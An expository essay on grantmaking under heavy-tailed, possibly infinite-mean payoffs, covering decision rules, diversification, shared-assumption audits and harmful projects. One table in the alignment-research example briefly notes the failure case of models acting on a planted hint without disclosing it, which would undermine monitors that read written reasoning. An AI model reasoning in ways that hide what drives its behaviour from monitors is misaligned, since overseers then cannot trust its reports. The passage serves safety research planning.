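The evidence on research payoffs is consistent with tail exponents from about 0.6 to 1.5, so a funder can't tell whether the average payoff is finite. Philosophers and economists have studied choices without a finite average mainly through coin-tossing games, and have proposed several alternatives to expected value. When projects' gains have the same distribution with an infinite mean, every rule that ranks the ways to split a budget ranks the equal split highest, but the rules give different rankings when the projects differ.

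### Two games without a finite average

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The probability of that prize is 2^(−n), so each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payoff, and the sum is infinite. A player who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, but Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20.

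Infinite expected values also make unequal options look equal. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game for every sequence of tosses. It is plainly better, but both games have the same infinite expected value.

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2^n/n dollars when n is even. The contributions to the expected payoff are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ..., which add up to about 0.69 in that order. In *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (2014), Vallentyne and Lauwers add the same terms two gains and one loss at a time and get about 1.04. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game pays $1 more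 than the Pasadena game in every outcome, but comparing expected values can't rank it higher.

A fund is in the St. Petersburg situation when its gains have a tail exponent of 1 or less and its possible losses are small. It is in the Pasadena situation when its gains and its harms both have infinite means.

### Three ways to spend $10 million

To compare the rules, suppose payoffs are Pareto with α = 0.5, for which the probabilities for two equal grants have an exact formula. The fund can give $10 million to one ordinary project, $5 million to each of two ordinary projects, or $10 million to a better project that pays 1.9 times as much as an ordinary one would with the same luck. The projects' payoffs are independent. The table gives returns per dollar.

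| Measure | One ordinary project | Two ordinary projects | The better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Mean, each project's payoff capped at a million | 1,999 | 1,999 | 2,755 |
| Mean, fund's total capped at 50 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| Mean, fund's total capped at a million | 1,999 | 2,826 | 2,755 |
| Certain return with the same logarithmic utility | 7.4 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
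| Median | 4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Chance of more than 5 | 45% | 60% | 62% |
| Chance of more than 100 | 10% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

Two ordinary projects are more likely than one to exceed any level, which is why no row favours the single ordinary project. The better project is more likely than the pair to return more than any level below 10 per dollar, and the pair is more likely to exceed any level above 10. (A mixture of all three projects would do better still, but these options are enough to separate the rules.)

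### Capping the payoffs

The simplest repair is to use the capped mean, which is finite but depends heavily on the cap. For a Pareto payoff with α = 0.8, it is

1 + 5 × (cap^0.2 − 1),

which is about 16 for a cap of a thousand, 75 for a million and 312 for a billion.

Suppose the fund could instead support a proven programme that returns 50 per dollar with certainty. With payoffs capped at a thousand, the risky project's expected return is 16, so the programme is about three times as good. With a cap of a million, the expected return is 75, so the risky project is better. The whole difference comes from payoffs above a thousand, which occur in about one in 250 projects. A fund would need thousands of projects to learn whether the higher figure is realistic, so in practice the person who chooses the cap decides which option the fund supports.

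The choice also depends on what the fund caps. If it caps each project's payoff, every split of the money among identical projects has the same mean, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to prefer one. If it caps its total payoff, splitting the money between two identical projects beats funding one at every cap. When one project is better than the other, the choice between funding both and funding only the better one depends on the cap.

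A cap is easier to defend when it describes a real limit, such as the total harm a disaster could do, because the staff can then use evidence to argue about its size. If no such limit is known, they should calculate the mean at several caps and treat the decision as unsettled if the ranking of the options changes.

### Bounded and logarithmic utility

Another approach is to keep the payoffs and change how much the funder values them. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility for the St. Petersburg game in 1738, which makes the game worth the same as a guaranteed $4. For a Pareto payoff, the expected logarithm is 1/α, which is finite for every exponent α.

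Expected logarithmic utility can still be infinite if the prizes grow fast enough, as in a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* where the prize is $10 to the power 2^n. A more practical problem for a grantmaker is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if all the grants might return nothing, every split has an expected utility of minus infinity. The funder can avoid this by adding a fixed amount to the total, such as the value of its other work, but the ranking may then depend on that amount.

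A utility function with an upper limit works for any payoff. Sprenger and Heesen defend such a limit in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* with an argument from Robert Aumann. If utility had no limit, a person with a long and happy life should accept a gamble that offers a minuscule chance of something good enough and otherwise takes away everything they value.

They concede that bounded utility makes the price of a single game subjective, since two reasonable people can have different limits. *Vexing expectations* rejects restricting utility to bounded functions altogether. The objection matters little for identical infinite-mean gains, because an equal split is better for every increasing utility function. It matters more when choosing between the pair and the better project, because capping the total at 50 and capping it at a million both give bounded utilities, but they rank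 the two options differently.

### Quantiles and targets

A funder can also compare medians, other quantiles or the chance of passing a target. These are always finite, and the funder only has to choose the quantile or target, not estimate how large the largest payoffs could be.

Comparing options by a quantile can produce a tie when most grants fail. If each project has a 10% chance of any payoff, the median return is zero whether the funder backs one project or two. The chance of passing a target usually separates the options, but it ignores how far the total overshoots or falls short. If the target is 100 per dollar, a return of 99 counts the same as a return of zero.

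The usual reply is to check several targets. In the example, the better project comes out ahead at a target of 5 and the pair at 100, so checking shows that the choice depends on the target but doesn't settle which target to use. A funder with a real threshold, such as the smallest result that would change a policy, should use it.

### Stochastic dominance

If one option is at least as likely as another to exceed every target, the funder can choose it without specifying a target or a utility function. But this test, called first-order stochastic dominance, can't rank the pair against the better project.

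Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as a general rule of choice. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, because it would leave so many pairs of options unranked. He would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

Tarsney addresses the problem of unranked options by appealing to background uncertainty. The value of the world depends on much more than one decision, and if the rest is uncertain enough, many options that maximise expected value also become dominant. Suppose the funder cares about its return plus an independent background amount, whose error follows a two-sided exponential distribution with a scale of 300 per dollar. For every level, the pair is then more likely than the better project to bring the combined total above it. This is because the background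 averages the comparison at each level over a range of several hundred, and across that range the pair's advantage above 10 outweighs its disadvantage below 10.

This works only for a funder who cares about the combined total. A funder who must report what its own grants achieved would still find no dominance.

### Comparing payoffs rank by rank

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and adds up the differences in utility between outcomes at the same rank, which gives the same sum as Chen and Wang's quantile-by-quantile comparison. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game at every rank, even if the two games use separate coins.

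When utility is proportional to value, the sum gives the expected gain from splitting a budget. At α = 1, two equal grants are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more per dollar than one grant, which is $6.9 million on a $10 million budget. A hundred equal grants are worth ln 100, or about 4.6, more per dollar than one. The gain is infinite when α is below 1 and zero when α is above 1, because all splits then have the same finite mean.

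A funder shouldn't take that jump literally, since no record could distinguish an exponent α of 0.99 from 1.01. Capping utility removes the jump. If the funder's total return counts only up to a million per dollar, splitting between two projects raises the mean capped return by 41% at α = 0.5 and about 5% at α = 1.

The utility function still matters when projects differ. If utility is proportional to value, the pair beats the better project by an infinite margin, although it is ahead only in the best 44% of outcomes. If utility is logarithmic, the better project alone is preferable to the pair.

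Some comparisons have no answer under this rule, such as the average of three St. Petersburg games against a single game. In the upper tail, each time the payoff doubles, the average gains about a sixth of a dollar relative to the single game over part of the range and loses about a sixth over the rest. The gains and losses each add up to infinity, so their difference is undefined.

The main objection also applies to stochastic dominance. Dominance forbids a player from following the St. Petersburg game with a fair toss for double or nothing, because the toss leaves the overall chances of all the larger prizes unchanged but replaces the smallest prize, which has probability one half, with zero. This seems odd, because a fair bet should not make things worse. It also seems odd that the average of two such bets, one that doubles on heads and one that doubles on tails, is exactly the original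 game and therefore better than either bet. Meacham reports that several philosophers would give up dominance for such reasons.

Meacham keeps dominance and argues that the intuitions hold only for finite cases. Funders have another reason to accept his reply, because Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that the average of two independent infinite-mean gains is better than either gain alone, which is the same supposed oddity. Anyone who uses their theorem to justify spreading grants has already accepted that oddity.

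### Comparing payoffs outcome by outcome

Colyvan's relative expectation subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each state of the world and takes the expected value of the difference. Petrograd pays $1 more than St. Petersburg for every sequence of tosses, so its relative expectation over St. Petersburg is $1.

The rule is useful when two plans share their heavy-tailed part. Suppose both plans give $9 million to the same infinite-mean project. The first gives its remaining $1 million to a project with a mean return of 1.5 per dollar, and the second gives it to a project with a mean return of 2. The payoff from the shared project cancels, so the second plan is worth $0.5 million more.

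But relative expectation can't rank the splits this problem started with. Let A and B be the payoffs per dollar of two ordinary projects. Giving half the money to B instead of everything to A changes the return by (B − A)/2. The average gain and the average loss from this change are both infinite, so it has no expected value.

Meacham raises similar objections. If different coins decide the Altadena and Pasadena games, relative expectation no longer ranks them, although nothing important has changed. Relative expectation also doesn't apply when the choice affects the probabilities of the states. The rank-by-rank comparison avoids both problems because it uses only each option's own distribution. Relative expectation is still easier to use when both plans share most of the portfolio.

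### Weak expectation

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran suggests valuing a game by its average payoff over many plays. The weak expectation is the number that this average is almost certain to be close to after enough plays. For the Pasadena game it is about 0.69. A player who repeatedly pays slightly more than that to play will almost certainly lose money in the long run, and Easwaran argues that this should also guide a single play.

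Vallentyne and Lauwers give the exact conditions for a finite weak expectation. As x grows, x times the probability of a gain or loss larger than x must shrink to zero, and the mean payoff, calculated with all gains and losses larger than x set to zero, must converge to a finite number. For a Pareto payoff, the product is x^(1−α), which stays at 1 when α = 1 and grows when α is smaller. So no Pareto payoff with an infinite mean has a finite weak expectation, and the rule can't value a single grant. It also can't value the difference (B − A)/2, because its tails are just as heavy.

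Weak expectation and the dominance theorems don't overlap. The condition Vincent uses for dominance at all weights is that this same product never falls as x rises, so a positive payoff that meets it can't have a product that shrinks to zero.

Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument from repeated play ignores outcomes with tiny probabilities, and that the choice of which to ignore is arbitrary. Ignoring the rare large losses makes the Pasadena game look infinitely good, and ignoring the rare large gains makes it look infinitely bad. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of a single play.

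Sprenger and Heesen prove that players with different bounded utilities will come to agree on the price of the average of many plays, and that this price is the weak expectation. The result requires a weak expectation to exist, so a fund with infinite-mean grants can't expect the same agreement, however many grants it makes.

### When the exponent itself is unknown

So far we have assumed that the funder knows α. In practice, even a good record leaves the staff with a wide range of possible values. If they give any probability to an exponent of 1 or less, their overall expected payoff is infinite, because infinity times any positive probability is still infinite.

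Expected value can depend mostly on a scenario that the staff consider unlikely. If they think there is a 95% chance that α is 1.5, which gives a mean of 3, and a 5% chance that it is 0.8, then with a cap of a million the overall mean is 6.6, and 57% of it comes from the unlikely case. With a cap of a billion, the mean is 18, and the unlikely case's share is 85%.

Ruling out infinite means doesn't always make the expected payoff finite. If α is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, each possible mean, α/(α − 1), is finite, but the means rise so steeply as α approaches 1 that their average is infinite.

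Uncertainty about α also makes the overall tail heavier than the midpoint of its range would suggest. If α is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5, the chance of a payoff above a million is about 1 in 50,000. If α were known to be 1.05, the midpoint, the chance would be about 1 in 2 million. A funder who plugs in a best estimate of α will badly underestimate the chance of an enormous success.

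This matters most for a funder trying to reach a threshold. In the example with 95% on 1.5 and 5% on 0.8, suppose the target is 1,000 per dollar. The table compares one grant with a hundred equal grants to identical projects.

| | One grant | A hundred grants |
|---|---|---|
| If α is 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 316,000 |
| If α is 0.8 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 |
| Averaged over the two | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 2,000 |

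The staff should spread even though they are 95% sure that doing so cuts the chance of success tenfold. If α is 1.5, they are very unlikely to reach the target whether or not they spread, so the decision matters mainly if α is 0.8. A probability of about 0.5% that α is 0.8 is enough to favour spreading at this target, and about 2.5% is enough at a target of 100 per dollar. If the payoffs were losses, the same small probability would be a reason not to spread.

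### A split that doesn't depend on the exponent

A risk-averse funder with identical, independent Pareto gains doesn't need to know α, because the equal split is best whether or not the mean is finite. It is best for each possible α, so it is also best whatever probabilities the staff assign to those values. The projects can even have different exponents, provided the staff can't tell which ones have the heavier tails. Samuelson's argument for equal weights still applies, because it needs only interchangeable projects and a finite expected utility, which bounded utility guarantees.

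Among funders with identical independent gains, only those who seek risk or want to pass a high target can regret an equal split.

The exponent matters again under any of these conditions:

- **The funder has a high target and is nearly certain that α is above 1.** One large grant then gives the best chance, but the table above shows how close to certain the staff have to be.
- **The staff can tell good projects from ordinary ones.** For a funder with a high target, the best weights depend very strongly on α.
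- **Each extra grant costs staff time.** Above 1, extra grants are worth nothing to a risk-neutral funder, so even a small fixed cost favours a single grant. At α = 1, a hundred grants are worth 4.6 per dollar more than one, which would pay for a lot of staff time.
- **There is a safe alternative.** Whether the risky projects beat a certain 50 per dollar depends on α, on the cap and on the funder's utility.
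- **The heavy tail consists of losses.** Spreading then helps a risk-averse funder only if α is above 1.

### Unequal projects and an unknown exponent

This example again uses 100 proposals, one of them twice as good as the rest, and a funder who wants the best chance of a very large total. The table shows how much of that chance three simple allocations lose compared with the best weights for each exponent. The figures come from the single-big-jump formula.

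| Tail exponent α | Equal split | Three quarters to the best, the rest spread equally | Everything to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 37% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 14% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 35% | 0% |

The mixed allocation never loses more than 37% of the best possible chance of reaching the target, so it suits a funder who wants to avoid a serious mistake at any exponent in the range. But these percentages are relative to very different chances. With a target of 1,000 per dollar, the best possible chance is about 1 in 100 at α = 0.8 and 1 in 11,000 at α = 1.5, so losing a third of it matters far more at α = 0.8.

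If the two exponents are equally likely, the equal split has a 0.50% chance of reaching the target, the mixed allocation 0.44% and the best project alone 0.35%. The funder should then choose weights close to the optimal ones for α = 0.8, which give the best project about $1.4 million of the $10 million. A lower target would strengthen the case for funding the best project alone, because the chance of reaching the target would no longer be negligible at α = 1.5.

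## Finding assumptions that several projects share

The decision rules so far mostly treat projects as independent, but research projects often aren't. Several may rest on one assumption and all fail if it is false. Their value may also depend on one outside event that would make every success worth more. Fama's common market factor is a link of this kind. A shared assumption mainly affects the chance of getting any success, while a shared multiplier, such as the outside event, also affects the chance of a very large total.

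### Ten projects on one assumption

Suppose ten projects rest on one assumption that holds with probability one half. Each has a 20% chance of a hit if the assumption holds and zero if it doesn't, so its overall chance is 10%. When the assumption holds, at least one project hits with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so the overall chance of at least one hit is 45%. If the ten were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

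| Chance of a hit, per project | Expected hits if the assumption holds | At least one hit, independent projects | At least one hit, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 65% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.00% | 0.99% |

Sharing the assumption bunches the hits together but doesn't change their expected number, which is 1 in the top row and 0.01 in the bottom row. In the top row, the projects average two hits when the assumption holds, and a funder who needs just one gains nothing from the second. In the bottom row, two or more hits occur only about once in 11,000 tries, so sharing the assumption barely lowers the chance of getting at least one.

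How much a shared assumption lowers the chance of at least one hit depends mainly on the expected number of hits if the assumption holds. When that number is 0.1 or less, sharing lowers the chance by less than 5% in relative terms. The number can be larger even when each project is unlikely to succeed, if there are many projects or the assumption is unlikely to be true. For example, if a thousand projects each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one hit is 63% if they are independent and 43% if they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. With ten such projects, the chance is 1.00% if they are independent and 0.65% if they share an assumption that has a 1% chance of being true.

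The same number determines how much the fund should give up for variety. Suppose it can replace five of the ten projects with five that rest on a different, independent assumption that also has probability one half. At 10% per project, the swap raises the chance of a hit from 45% to 56%, and it is worth making if the new projects each have at least a 4% chance. At 0.1% per project, the fund should refuse the swap if the new projects are even 1% less likely to succeed. If the new projects work only when the original assumption fails, the chance of a hit in the 10% case is 67%, slightly better than with ten independent projects.

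Sharing an assumption affects the chance of getting any hit, but it hardly changes the chance of a very large total, even when hits are common. Suppose a fund makes ten equal grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit, and wants a return of more than 1,000 per dollar. Successful projects have Pareto payoffs with α = 0.7, independent in size. One project then has to pay more than 10,000 per dollar, and the chance that one does is about 0.16% whether or not the projects share the assumption. Spreading the money over all ten also remains better than backing one, because the theorem for projects that usually pay nothing holds however the successes depend on each other.

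### Correlation and tail dependence

Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two payoffs move together, but it requires finite variances, so power-law payoffs with α of 2 or less have no defined correlation. The staff can still calculate a sample correlation from their records, but the one or two largest payoffs will mostly determine it.

Correlation can also fail to reveal a shared assumption. In the example, the correlation between two projects' hits is 0.11 when each has a 10% chance and 0.001 when each has a 0.1% chance, although the assumption is equally important to both pairs. A fund that backs long shots has to read the proposals to find shared assumptions, because it won't discover them by looking for correlations in past results.

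Tail dependence measures how strongly extreme payoffs tend to occur together. Its coefficient, λ, is the probability that one project's payoff is in the top 1% of its distribution, given that another's is in the top 1% of its own, in the limit as the 1% shrinks towards zero. λ is 0 for independent payoffs and 1 for identical ones, and it exists for many payoffs whose mean and variance are infinite. It is also 0 for two normal payoffs with a correlation of 0.9.

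A shared assumption does not create tail dependence by itself. If project A pays an enormous amount, the assumption must be true, which doubles project B's chance of a hit in the example. But the chance that B's payoff is also enormous still shrinks to zero as the threshold for "enormous" rises.

Tail dependence appears when a common factor multiplies the value of every success. For example, the spread of a technology could multiply the value of all research that makes it safer. Suppose project i returns R·Y_i, where R is the common factor and Y_i is specific to the project. If R has the heavier tail, a huge return on one project usually means that R is huge, so the other successful projects also have large returns.

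### Why the turning point stays at α = 1

Consider an event in which the projects' payoffs add up to an enormous amount, and let s_i be project i's share of that amount. A fund with weights w_i then receives a fraction w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n of it. Under a power law, receiving only a fraction f of the payoff multiplies the chance of passing a high level by f^α. So if the payoffs have a common tail exponent and the pattern of shares settles down for very large events (multivariate regular variation), the chance that the fund passes a high level is proportional to

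the average of (w_1·s_1 + … + w_n·s_n)^α over the possible patterns of shares.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2022) use this average to compare portfolios in *Asymptotic Analysis of Portfolio Diversification*. When projects are independent, one project has the whole amount, so the formula reduces to the sum of w_i^α from the single big jump. When their payoffs are identical, every share is 1/n, so the weights don't matter.

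The formula also shows why α = 1 is still the dividing line. At α = 1 the average is a plain weighted sum, so it doesn't matter whether the extremes come together or separately. Below 1, the power function is concave, so the power of an average is at least the average of the powers, and spreading across projects with the same distribution can't lower the chance of a very large total. Above 1, the function is convex, and spreading can't raise that chance.

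Barbe, Fougères and Genest (2006), in *On the Tail Behavior of Sums of Dependent Risks*, reached the same result at α = 1 and still called it possibly the "most puzzling observation" of their work.

Dependence changes the size of the effect. Suppose a fraction λ of each project's very large payoffs come from common events that pay every project the same amount, and the rest come from events specific to that project. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* includes a stable version of this model. The chance of a very large total from a hundred equal grants is then λ + (1 − λ) × 100^(1−α) times the chance from a single grant.

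| Tail exponent α | λ = 0 (independent) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1 |

Across a row, stronger dependence lowers the chance of a very large total when the mean is infinite and raises it when the mean is finite. Barbe and colleagues report that Alink, Löwe and Wüthrich proved this pattern in 2004 for pairs of payoffs with Archimedean copulas. A copula describes how payoffs depend on each other, separately from how large each tends to be, and an Archimedean copula usually has a single number that sets the strength of the dependence. Barbe and colleagues expected the pattern to hold for any number of payoffs but couldn't prove it.

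When losses have a finite mean, insurers quickly lose the benefit of diversification as their portfolios become more dependent. Alink, Löwe and Wüthrich (2005), in *Analysis of the Expected Shortfall of Aggregate Dependent Risks*, calculated how much capital merging two motor insurance portfolios with α = 3 would save, measuring risk by the average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases. The saving was 33.7% for independent portfolios, 16.0% at λ = 0.25 and 6.2% at λ = 0.5.

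### Evidence from particular kinds of dependence

Several papers find that the turning point is at α = 1 for particular dependence structures. *Heavy tails and copulas* (Ibragimov and Prokhorov, 2016) shows that diversification doesn't reduce Value-at-Risk for a large class of dependent losses with α of 1 or less. An earlier working paper, *Fat tails and copulas*, begins with the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula. This case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copula behaves like independence for extreme payoffs, as Barbe and colleagues show. The extension to copulas with tail dependence is more informative. *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness* (Ibragimov and Walden) reaches the same conclusion for losses with several common shocks, provided the investor can hold all the risks.

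These results concern Value-at-Risk, and those in the copula papers apply to very large losses. The strongest result for a shared multiplier holds at every level. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that spreading enlarges the total for every choice of the projects' own parts Y_i if and only if the probability that the multiplier R exceeds 1/u is a concave function of u. This is the same kind of condition that governed payoffs arriving as random jumps, and Pareto multipliers with α of 1 or less meet it.

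The proof is short when R is Pareto with α = 1. Let B be the weighted average of the projects' own parts. The total exceeds x when R exceeds x/B, which has probability B/x, or 1 if B is larger than x. This probability is concave in B, so variation in B lowers the average probability. Spreading the money reduces that variation if the projects are interchangeable.

Suppose each project returns RY per dollar, where R is a multiplier shared by all the projects and Y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. R is Pareto with α = 0.5, and each project independently has a 10% chance of success. One project returns more than 10 per dollar with probability 3.2%. Ten equal grants together do so with probability 7.9%, compared with about 10% if each project had its own multiplier.

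The gain can be much smaller than this. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem on steps towards equality to payoffs with a common shock. In their model λ is 2^(−α), or 0.71 at α = 0.5. A hundred equal grants then raise the chance of a very large total by only 13%, not tenfold, and adding more grants barely raises it further. The theorem shows the direction of the effect, but a funder who has to pay staff to manage the extra grants also needs to know its size.

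Miao and colleagues point out that the dominance result may fail if payoffs are only positively dependent, meaning more likely to be large together than independent payoffs would be. The staff therefore need a reason to believe the projects share a particular link, such as a common multiplier, before relying on these theorems.

### Weights when only some projects are linked

The case for equal weights here, like Samuelson's argument, needs interchangeable projects. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* proves that for positive stable payoffs with α below 1, every step towards equal weights enlarges the total at every time horizon if and only if the payoffs are interchangeable. Interchangeable payoffs may be independent, identical or anything in between. If nine projects share a multiplier and a tenth doesn't, the ten aren't interchangeable, even if each has the same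 payoff distribution on its own.

The formula for the average over patterns gives the weights in that case. At α = 0.5, a threshold-seeking funder should give the tenth project 10% of the money if it is no different from the others (λ = 0), 20% if half of the nine projects' very large payoffs come from common events (λ = 0.5), and 50% if the nine always pay the same (λ = 1). Ignoring the link and using equal weights reduces the chance of a very large total only modestly, by 1% at λ = 0.5 and 11% at λ = 1.

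Cui and colleagues do the corresponding calculation for investors who want to reduce extreme losses. When α is above 1, one set of weights is best unless the extremes follow a very rigid pattern. They estimated the exponent and the pattern of shares from market prices, and their portfolios had low losses in later periods. A research fund has no comparable data on its proposals. The method also requires all payoffs to have the same exponent, and *Portfolio optimization for heavy-tailed assets* (2015) acknowledges that separate estimates would hardly ever agree. Grantmakers can use the formula to see which way to move money and by roughly how much, but not to set exact weights.

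### Auditing a research portfolio

Since past results won't reveal the shared assumptions, the staff have to list them. A workable audit has five steps.

1. For each project, write down what has to be true for its results to be useful, even if the researchers do everything they promise.
2. Mark the assumptions that appear under several projects, and add up the money that depends on each. Note separately anything that would multiply the value of all the successes.
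3. For each shared assumption, write down a finding that would refute it, what it would cost to look for that finding, and how likely the assumption is to be true.
4. Estimate the number of hits to expect if the assumption holds. If it is above about 0.1, move some money to projects that would survive a refutation.
5. Where a test is cheap, pay for it before making most of the grants.

Testing a shared assumption can be worthwhile even when spreading projects over different assumptions gains almost nothing. This is true of the ten projects that each have a 0.1% chance of a hit and share an assumption that holds with probability one half. If a test reveals whether the assumption is true, and the fund can switch to ten comparable projects elsewhere when it is false, the chance of a hit rises from 0.99% to 1.49%. The test would be worth up to about a third of the budget, because its result applies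 to all ten projects. If each project rested on its own assumption, the fund would have to run ten tests to learn as much.

AI alignment research, which develops techniques to keep AI systems from causing harm, is a good field for trying the audit. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, review seven techniques and ask which conditions would make several of them fail together. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many such conditions, though with notable variation. The table takes its first four assumptions from their paper and adds one about monitoring, which they leave out. The tests are examples of what a funder could ask for.

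| Assumption | Work that rests on it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise good behaviour when they see it | Training models on human ratings | Raters prefer answers with planted errors |
| The truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood | Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge | Judges side with the dishonest debater as often as the honest one |
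| Concepts such as honesty match stable patterns inside a model | Representation engineering, which finds and alters those patterns | The patterns stop predicting behaviour after further training |
| Models acquire most abilities before alignment training begins | Training on human or AI ratings, weak supervisors training stronger models, altering internal patterns | Developers adopt a method that teaches abilities and goals together |
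| A model's written reasoning shows what drives its behaviour | Monitors that read the reasoning for signs of planned harm, and investigations of why a model misbehaved | Models act on a planted hint without mentioning it |

Projects that look different can rely on the same assumption. Work on human ratings and the study of models' internal patterns need different skills, but both fit most easily into the current order of training steps. A fund that split its money between them would be more exposed to a change in training methods than you would expect from its list of topics.

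Suppose a fund has ten grants, and six of them need written reasoning to be informative. The staff think this assumption has a one-half probability of holding, and they give each project a 10% overall chance of a hit. They should expect 1.2 hits from the six if the assumption holds and none if it fails, so they should consider moving some of the money. The study of internal patterns is a good candidate because it is likely to matter more if written reasoning turns out to be misleading. A project that tries to keep reasoning readable belongs in neither group, because it makes the assumption more likely to hold and so raises the value of the six. The staff should also repeat the planted-hint test on new models, since an assumption that holds for one generation may fail for the next.

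Dung and Mai make a stronger case for variety than the long-shot example does. They imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the safeguards always fail together. They therefore recommend that research often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even when other techniques are more reliable.

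The two examples differ because a common cause of failure is disastrous for safeguards that would otherwise almost never fail together, but it makes little difference to ten long shots, which would usually all fail anyway. So the audit matters most for a funder building layers of protection, and least for one seeking a single breakthrough from projects that each have a tiny chance of producing it.

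The staff should mark assumptions that some fundable projects need and others don't, because any two projects share some assumption if it is described broadly enough. For example, one of Dung and Mai's general failure conditions is that developers may be unwilling to accept the cost of making a system safe, which could defeat almost any technique. Moving money between techniques does little to reduce that risk, so the fund should set it aside when choosing among them, though it may be a reason to fund work on the condition itself.

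## Handling projects that could do great harm

For projects that could do serious damage, the infinite-mean theorems count against diversifying. Whether adding projects increases the danger also depends on whether each new one takes over part of an exposure the fund already has or adds a new exposure.

### Dividing an exposure and adding exposures

An insurer reduces its total risk by subdividing, for instance by covering 1% of each of a hundred independent ships instead of the whole of one. If it covers a hundred whole ships instead of one, the standard deviation of its claims per ship falls to a tenth, but the standard deviation of its total claims rises tenfold. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, wrote that people misread the law of large numbers when they say that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships.

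Samuelson's criticism applied to people who refuse one favourable bet but accept a long series of them. Ross (1999) revisited the argument in *Adding Risks*, and accepting the series can be rational for some attitudes to risk. But the bets in this debate have a positive mean, so the defence doesn't extend to projects whose possible harms have an infinite mean.

Suppose each of the fund's projects has an independent 1% chance of going wrong. If one does, the harm per dollar spent follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The table gives the chance that total harm exceeds $10 billion, calculated with the single-big-jump formula.

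| Grants | α = 0.7 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of $10 million | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Ten of $1 million | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten of $10 million | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 316,000 |
| One of $100 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

Dividing $10 million among ten projects doubles the chance of a disaster when the tail exponent α is 0.7 and cuts it by two thirds when α is 1.5. Adding nine more projects of $10 million each multiplies the chance by ten at any α, because each project has its own chance of causing a disaster.

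Chen and colleagues note that an agent who shares losses pays less when its own loss occurs but pays more often. Similarly, if each grant has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, making ten grants instead of one raises the chance of some harm from 1% to 9.6%.

The last two rows compare two ways of spending $100 million. At α = 0.7, ten separate projects are about twice as dangerous as one project ten times the size. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) proves the general version for losses with infinite mean: the sum of N separate losses is stochastically larger than one loss multiplied by N, even if N is random.

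A smaller research grant doesn't always mean less harm. A $1 million project that publishes a dangerous method may do as much damage as a $10 million project that publishes the same one. A fund that splits $10 million among ten such projects therefore faces the danger shown for ten grants of $10 million, although its budget hasn't grown.

More generally, if harm grows as the grant to the power γ, splitting a budget into n equal grants multiplies the chance of a very large harm by n^(1−γα), where α is the tail exponent. If quadrupling a grant doubles the harm, γ is 1/2, and splitting reduces the danger only when α is above 2. Most tail exponents reported for harms are well below 2.

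Ship insurance works because many owners each hold a small part of the risk. The public bears most of the harm from research and has no one else to share it with. Splitting a hundred risky projects among a hundred funders therefore exposes the same people as having one funder back them all.

### Exponents reported for harms

Chen and Wang's survey collects most of the available estimates. Hofert and Wüthrich studied nuclear accidents, Eling and Wirfs studied cyber losses, Moscadelli studied banks' operational losses, and Cirillo and Taleb studied epidemics.

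| Harm | Tail exponent α | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | Few accidents, and the estimate moves with the threshold |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | Small losses may go unreported |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7–1.2 | Only two of eight business lines are significantly below 1, despite more than 40,000 recorded losses |
| Deaths in epidemics | below 1 | Deaths can't exceed the population |
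| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 | Undetected fraud is missing |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | The range comes from seismic theory and includes 1 |
| Cost overruns in IT projects | 1 or less | Holds only in the tail |

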